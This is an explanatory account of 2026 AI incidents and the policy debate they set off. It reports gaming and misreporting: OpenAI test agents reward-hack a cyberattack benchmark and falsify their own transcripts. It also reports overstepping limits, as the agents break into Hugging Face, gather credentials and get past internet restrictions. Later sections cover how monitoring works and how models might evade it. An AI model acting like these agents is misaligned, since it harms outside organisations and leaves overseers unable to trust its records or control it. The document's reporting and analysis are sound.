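In April 2026, while Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's use of Claude, it withheld its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 for similar reasons in 2019, and many researchers thought it was a publicity stunt. This time the government took the danger seriously. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July Anthropic had suspended two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

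Limits on release protect against misuse by customers, but not against a model that attacks someone on its own initiative during a test inside the company, as happened in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must break in and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. The company was testing how capable its models were at cyberattacks, and ran the test without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an unreleased research model.

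OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could break in through the weakness the task specified, but these agents rarely gave up. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they all used the same internal service for installing software. On 8 July, a stuck agent found a way to leave a message there asking for help, and other agents found it and answered.

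METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched joined this improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for internal systems.

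Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Three days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network, which the agents had also broken into. OpenAI connected the two intrusions on 20 July and announced its role the next day.

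OpenAI could have known much sooner. Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed them, along with unauthorised internet access. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. The managers who handled the outage did not know about the message board. Their staff accidentally erased it while rebuilding the service, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

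### What the agents were after

OpenAI and METR agree on most of the facts but emphasise different explanations for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says a main cause was that the agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents' reasoning shows that the two explanations are compatible.

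1. An agent decides that its task is impossible and looks for a way to cheat.
2. Within about four hours, agents on the message board work out how the test generates its flags, so they can produce the right answer to any task.
3. They read the published paper about the test and conclude that the scorer also checks how an agent got its flag. If so, an agent that submits a flag it got by cheating will fail.
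4. They start joint projects to make a cheat look legitimate by altering the target software, the scorer or their own records.
5. To fool the scorer they need to know more about it, and hundreds of them search Hugging Face's systems for clues.

OpenAI's version of the test did not have the check the agents expected, so they could have submitted their flags at step 2 and passed without breaking into another company.

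This is reward hacking, which Wiener had illustrated with a bottle factory and Amodei's 2016 paper with a cleaning robot. The main difference is that the agents cooperated. One agent directed much of the cheating and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ended their own runs, at the risk of failing, to gather information for the others. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access in case the group could use them. That resembles the third step of Bostrom's argument, in which systems with very different goals all seek resources, although these agents sought them only to pass a test.

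Agents could also persuade one another to resume actions they had paused. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not damage real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. But some agents that found the board recognised what was happening and refused to join, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

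In Redwood's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reported that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But they did learn to falsify their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. More than 7% of the transcripts contained such entries, though all the ones the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests. Companies that rely on transcripts to check what their agents did would still have reason to worry.

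METR disclosed the limits of its work. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledged that it knew while drafting the report that it might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's account, so the evidence about what OpenAI missed, and when, comes from OpenAI.

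### Incidents at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. These breaches involved human error in setting up the tests, so they are weaker evidence that models can defeat safeguards than the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents found previously unknown flaws.

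The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents at all the major AI companies. METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results. Pointer (2026) reported in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that, by October, agents had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies.

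### Carelessness or loss of control

In July Fortune offered the reassuring interpretation that OpenAI's models did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Transcripts published a month later contradict the claim that the models did not know. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, called this "arguably unauthorized" and continued in order to get the solution. Carreira may well be right that the agents meant no harm, but Wiener's argument does not depend on malice.

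Carelessness is a better explanation than uncontrollable technology. Alberto mentions "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence" as a possibility in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and OpenAI's own findings support it. The company already monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

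But carelessness explains only why nobody stopped the agents. No employee chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to work together. Even a hundredfold reduction in such behavior may not be enough at this scale, because one agent's request for help set off the July incident. As a made-up example, if each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board, a company running 30,000 agents should expect three to try.

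On 3 September, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws called the behaviour of such agents a "warning shot", the same term OpenAI used. People who had been warning about loss of control could now cite a dated event with a known victim, and the company responsible had published what the agents wrote.

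### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In June, before the attack, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called for a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Quartz reported that they thought the industry might be approaching it.

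Employees of several companies made a similar request in late July in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were requesting preparation for future coordination, not a slowdown now. The 2023 pause letter had demanded a pause that outsiders could verify when nobody had agreed on how to verify one, and the employees were asking for that missing method to be developed.

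A copy of the signatory list saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 people. Of these, 267 (about 24%) were anonymous, compared with nearly half of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024. The total soon passed 1,200. An employee who joins so many colleagues takes less of a risk than Kokotajlo did, and the modest request probably also made signing easier.

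The letter was addressed to the government because AI companies were racing each other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among the people building AI that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down first. Altman said that week that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

### Coxon's resignation

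On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit the industry. He posted on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity in the company when he left.

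Several of his former colleagues agreed with him in public. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, thought it could happen within a few years. Hubinger and Marks used their own names and still worked at Anthropic, whereas most of OpenAI's critics in 2024 had left before they spoke or had withheld their names.

The posts are good evidence of what some AI researchers believe, because Coxon gave up money to make his claim and people in a position to know confirmed it, but they add little evidence that the belief is true. A senior House Democrat said that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Dozens of other members called for urgent action.

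### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Four days after Coxon resigned, the chief executive of his former employer called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had been convinced by the Hugging Face attack and by AI's much faster progress since roughly that summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors.

Amodei conceded that the attack had hurt no one and had done minimal economic damage, but he argued that a group of agents with the same misalignment and greater capabilities could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This responds to people who judge the danger by the harm done in July. But his argument depends on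 capabilities growing faster than companies learn to correct such behaviour, which is why he wanted to slow that growth. His description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" goes further than the evidence. OpenAI found that they got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop, and some refused to take part.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

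1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
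3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said pacing meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outsiders confirm this, rather than halting training or technical progress. He also wanted to keep the American lead over China. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, lists his support for restrictions on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for better protection against model theft.

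He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 models could act on their own and cheat, so he thought researchers would learn far more from an extra year or two of study. A signatory of the pause letter could answer that governments would also have used the time, and would have had rules in place by 2026.

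A company that can't see whether its competitors have slowed down has to assume that they haven't. Permanent evaluators could address this cause of racing by reporting whether competitors have slowed down, but they can't stop a training run. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause less than seven months earlier because it did not want to stop alone. The essay is consistent with that decision, since the only step Anthropic took by itself did not require it to slow down.

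In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responded to a follow-up essay that Amodei published in November. He argued that Anthropic's standards were still "woefully inadequate". He also objected that by racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages others to race too.

### How the other executives answered

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Musk first replied, "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would not have prevented the July attack, since the model mainly responsible for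 it had never been released.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Altman's promise matched its first step, and Musk offered no policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, ETV Bharat reported. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

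### What the companies stopped, and for how long

By the time Amodei published his essay, OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some of their work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and moved staff to security and alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that the company had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

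OpenAI's large run was still on hold on 26 August, when the company published its account of the Hugging Face attack. It restarted the run two days later, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The company now required automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

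On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet restriction and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

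OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. It is unclear whether OpenAI has resumed training. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (4 December 2026), a survey of the debate, does not mention an end to the pause.

Alberto also records the suspicion that Amodei's essay was a marketing ploy before a share offering. Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, so it had a reason to impress investors. But shelving a finished model costs revenue, and OpenAI also postponed its share offering, which is hard to explain as publicity. Still, the companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again, and outsiders could do little to check either decision.

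### What the polls found

The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled American adults from 24 to 28 September, while OpenAI's second pause was in the news. It found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share choosing "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

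A majority thought AI was moving too fast, but there was no majority for stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. But very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Amodei took roughly the same position.

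Americans were cautious about AI long before the incidents, so the incidents may not explain these results. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of 1,001 voters surveyed in July 2023 preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, though an organisation that favours caution had commissioned the survey. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, while the rest preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The pollsters asked different questions, so their figures can't show whether opinion changed in 2026. Fox did repeat one question, and the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen by 7 points in two years, to 63%, before any of the incidents.

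The incidents may have changed what people worry about. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of adults rated the risks to society as high, and 17% of those, or about one in ten adults overall, gave people's ability to control AI as their main reason. The eight in ten who called human control important a year later were answering a direct question, so repeating Pew's open-ended question would be a better test.

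In the September poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

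## What legislatures and governments did in 2026

In April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met AI executives and academics to share their worries about AI. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible rules, AP reported. Many members brought up Anthropic's Mythos, which only selected customers could then use. They also discussed pornographic deepfakes, AI's energy use and the possibility that a model would refuse to help soldiers kill. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them he didn't think AI was "going to kill us" but wanted the government to fund safety research, much as the White House committee had recommended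 in 2016.

The White House had already asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its legislative framework of 20 March, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Associated Press lists the framework's requests as protecting children, holding down electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching Americans to use AI, none of which is about catastrophic risk.

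### A June draft and a September rush

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It borrowed SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk and would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how AI systems are built, for a period of three years.

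The draft would have had to go through as many as eight committees as a single bill, so its writers split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

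Most of Congress took up the subject only after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. The next day Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session. Senator Josh Hawley notified Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Bernie Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing on AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* also quotes Ted Cruz, who had led the push to block state AI laws a year earlier, as saying "This is scary stuff." Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, hoped to pass a bill on nuclear and biological threats. Cruz also shared social media posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with liberal-funded nonprofits, but Coxon said the decision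 to leave was his own.

OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described the moment using Kingdon's term "policy window": "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

On 14 September the House had four working days left before a six-week election recess. That day the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, Chinese access to chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush.

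### What the main proposals would do

The proposals differ mainly in what they would make developers do and who could stop a model.

| Proposal | What developers must do | Incident reports | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release | The department gathers data on the likelihood of incidents | The Energy Department, by withholding approval, with fines of $1 million a day for releasing a model anyway |
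| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan, July) | Publish plans for managing severe risks and accept reviews by licensed outside organisations | Required | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran, July) | Keep the ability to suspend or shut down their systems | Within 15 days | The Homeland Security Department, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, September) | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophe and accept government auditors | Companies report catastrophic dangers | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
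| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September) | Halt advanced development until a new agency sets rules, and never build superintelligence | Not in the sponsors' summary | The new agency, backed by prison terms |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Test models, publish safety plans and accept reviews by registered evaluators | Required for major incidents | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

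Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing in 2023 without success. Their newer bill would put federal employees in charge of testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and directs testers to look for loss of control and "scheming behavior". Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). That description fits any rule that requires approval before release, so it is an objection only if the government is likely to block safe models or delay them so long that they lose their value.

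Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Meta had fought SB 1047, which set a similar standard. Now the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was discussing such a standard with Cruz. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as AI-designed weapons, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

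The Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began during a test that used an unreleased model. A switch would not have been enough anyway, because OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were responsible. If the bill had covered tests, its 15-day reporting rule might have helped more than its switch, since OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised internet access in May.

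The Sanders–Casar bill would turn the previous year's open letter on superintelligence into criminal law. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who tried to evade the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Matching people across a broad range of tasks is a much lower bar than outperforming the best people at nearly everything, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models meet it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions more testable criteria, such as breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when someone tries to shut the system down. The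 number of these criteria a model would have to meet could determine whether the bill bans current products or only future technology.

Employees of AI companies endorsed the proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of current development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

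Two other bills, Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, would let victims sue companies whose agents hack them. Both would create the kind of statutory right to sue that Hunt lacked in Hawaii, but only for people an agent has already harmed.

### The case against binding limits

President Trump argued against new AI regulation, citing growth and competition with China. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A week earlier he had said that existing law already gave the government adequate powers. He wrote that strong regulation would drive the companies asking for it into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the idea that AI would destroy the world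 a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Johnson warned that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

The point about China is serious, because limits on American companies alone would give Chinese competitors time to catch up. But it is also a reason to keep advanced chips from China, and the administration's record on that was mixed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

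Trump's claim about existing powers has some support. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to its two most advanced models on 12 June, and it could not restore access until 1 July. None of the proposed bills was needed for this. But export controls govern who may receive a technology and do not set safety standards for developers.

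The administration otherwise preferred voluntary arrangements. In June Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release. In August officials introduced a voluntary security review. The Straits Times reported that the review's terms were unclear and that industry observers doubted its force.

Diplomacy made limited progress. Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Senator Chris Van Hollen had urged the administration to discuss safety rules and testing with China. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. These measures could help keep the two countries from mistaking a rogue agent for a foreign attack,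 but they don't limit what either country builds.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House said it covered "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. The companies promised internal safety controls, a board committee, and internal and external audits. The external audits went beyond the 2023 White House commitments, but Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined those commitments, did not sign the accord.

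Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but no statute requires the companies to comply. A regulator therefore cannot fine a company for dismissing its auditor, and a company that complies has no obvious legal claim against a competitor that doesn't. The accord left room for later regulation, and a legislator could now ask why a company that had agreed to outside audits would oppose a law requiring them. The same argument was available after the Seoul commitments in 2024, but California's governor still vetoed SB 1047 that year.

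### Testimony in Washington and New York

On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Hawley's subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their own research by the end of 2028. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives three reasons why misaligned systems will become harder to catch: they increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to alter the evidence. This was also a criticism of most of the bills in Congress, which rely on tests and audits.

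He recommended much more transparency, complaining that METR had investigated only one of several incidents. He also recommended limiting how companies use their computing power. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development, and he suggested reducing that share to about 10%. The rest could go to serving customers or to safety research.

The proposal targets recursive self-improvement more directly than a ban on a finished system, but limiting research to a fixed share of computing power loses its effect as companies grow. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and cuts the amount used for research from 50 units to 10. If its total doubles every year, 10% will again amount to 50 units after about 2.3 years. A regulator would also need inspectors inside the company, because outsiders can count chips but can't easily see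 what the chips are being used for. Kokotajlo proposed judging whether companies had slowed down by whether progress towards automated research fell visibly below its earlier trend.

Five days later he testified again, to the New York City Council, alongside Coxon and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Turner said the United States might be "racing to build" its own adversary. RTTNews (2026) reported that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered questions under oath, and that council officials pressed them on whether they could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, received a subpoena but did not attend. The council obtained sworn statements from the other four companies, although a city council is poorly placed to regulate frontier AI. Google's witness supported a single federal framework.

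### What the states added

Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring annual independent audits of whether frontier developers follow their safeguards, starting in 2028. No other state had done this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an auditing requirement in California in 2024, and New York lawmakers later dropped one. The audits check only whether a company follows its own plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass.

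OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the Illinois negotiations. Lehane called the approach "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. For companies, this is the best alternative to a federal law, provided the states keep copying one another. Connecticut broke from the pattern in 2026, when Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that a technology trade group had asked him to veto.

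### Anthropic's own bill

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill. It would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

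Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not block a model likely to kill only a few people. California's SB 53 has the same numerical thresholds, but uses them to determine which risks a company must plan for and report.

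The word "imminent" could be a bigger obstacle than the numbers. A government lawyer who wanted to stop a model after something like the July attack would have the same difficulty as Hunt in proving that harm was close, because nobody was hurt. In September Amodei estimated that the danger of a far more destructive group of agents was 6 to 12 months away, which a judge might not consider imminent. The FRONTIER Act uses the same word but lets the commerce secretary issue the order without going to a judge first.

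The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Four months earlier, officials had used export controls to halt Anthropic's models. Whether the clause would prevent another such halt depends on its wording, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting that power to one department and one court. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so whether the draft is consistent with that position depends on whether it is strong enough.

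### After the midterms

On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question did not separate AI from data centres, and many people who oppose data centres are worried about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes the cost of living and perceived corruption as the campaign's main themes. The result gave Democrats a reason to act on AI, but it is weak evidence that voters wanted a law about superintelligence.

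Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto", then added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need votes from about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

They still asked for more after winning. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a stricter FRONTIER Act that would keep tougher state laws in force and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Politico reported that it would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A federal bill appealed to companies mainly because it would give them a single set of rules, and the revision would remove most of that benefit. Republican votes in the Senate would also be harder to find without Obernolte.

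More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has leaders from both parties. Incoming committee chairs opposed a proposal for a select committee because they did not want to lose jurisdiction. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, wanted his kill switch bill passed before the new Congress met.

Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable demanded a halt to all frontier AI development. It organised a national walkout for 20 October, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners well outside AI safety, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. In early December it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a halt would give a slow-moving Congress time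 to write good legislation.

The freeze movement had asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons together. It drew enormous crowds, and the House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but there was no freeze. Conservatives thought a freeze would have preserved a Soviet advantage. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's description of the freeze as "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Irreplaceable is in a weaker position in one respect, because satellites could count missile silos, while nobody has an equally reliable way to detect an AI training run in another country. But the leading AI companies were American, so a freeze would not have preserved a Chinese lead.

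### What became law

By early December Congress had passed no law regulating frontier AI, and the Associated Press found no consensus on what one should contain. The eleven bills that cleared committee in July had not reached the House floor by mid-September, and the Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. The federal government's new safety measures for frontier AI were the voluntary review and the accord. States passed more legislation. By a trade group's count, they enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%, though most of those laws have little to do with catastrophe.

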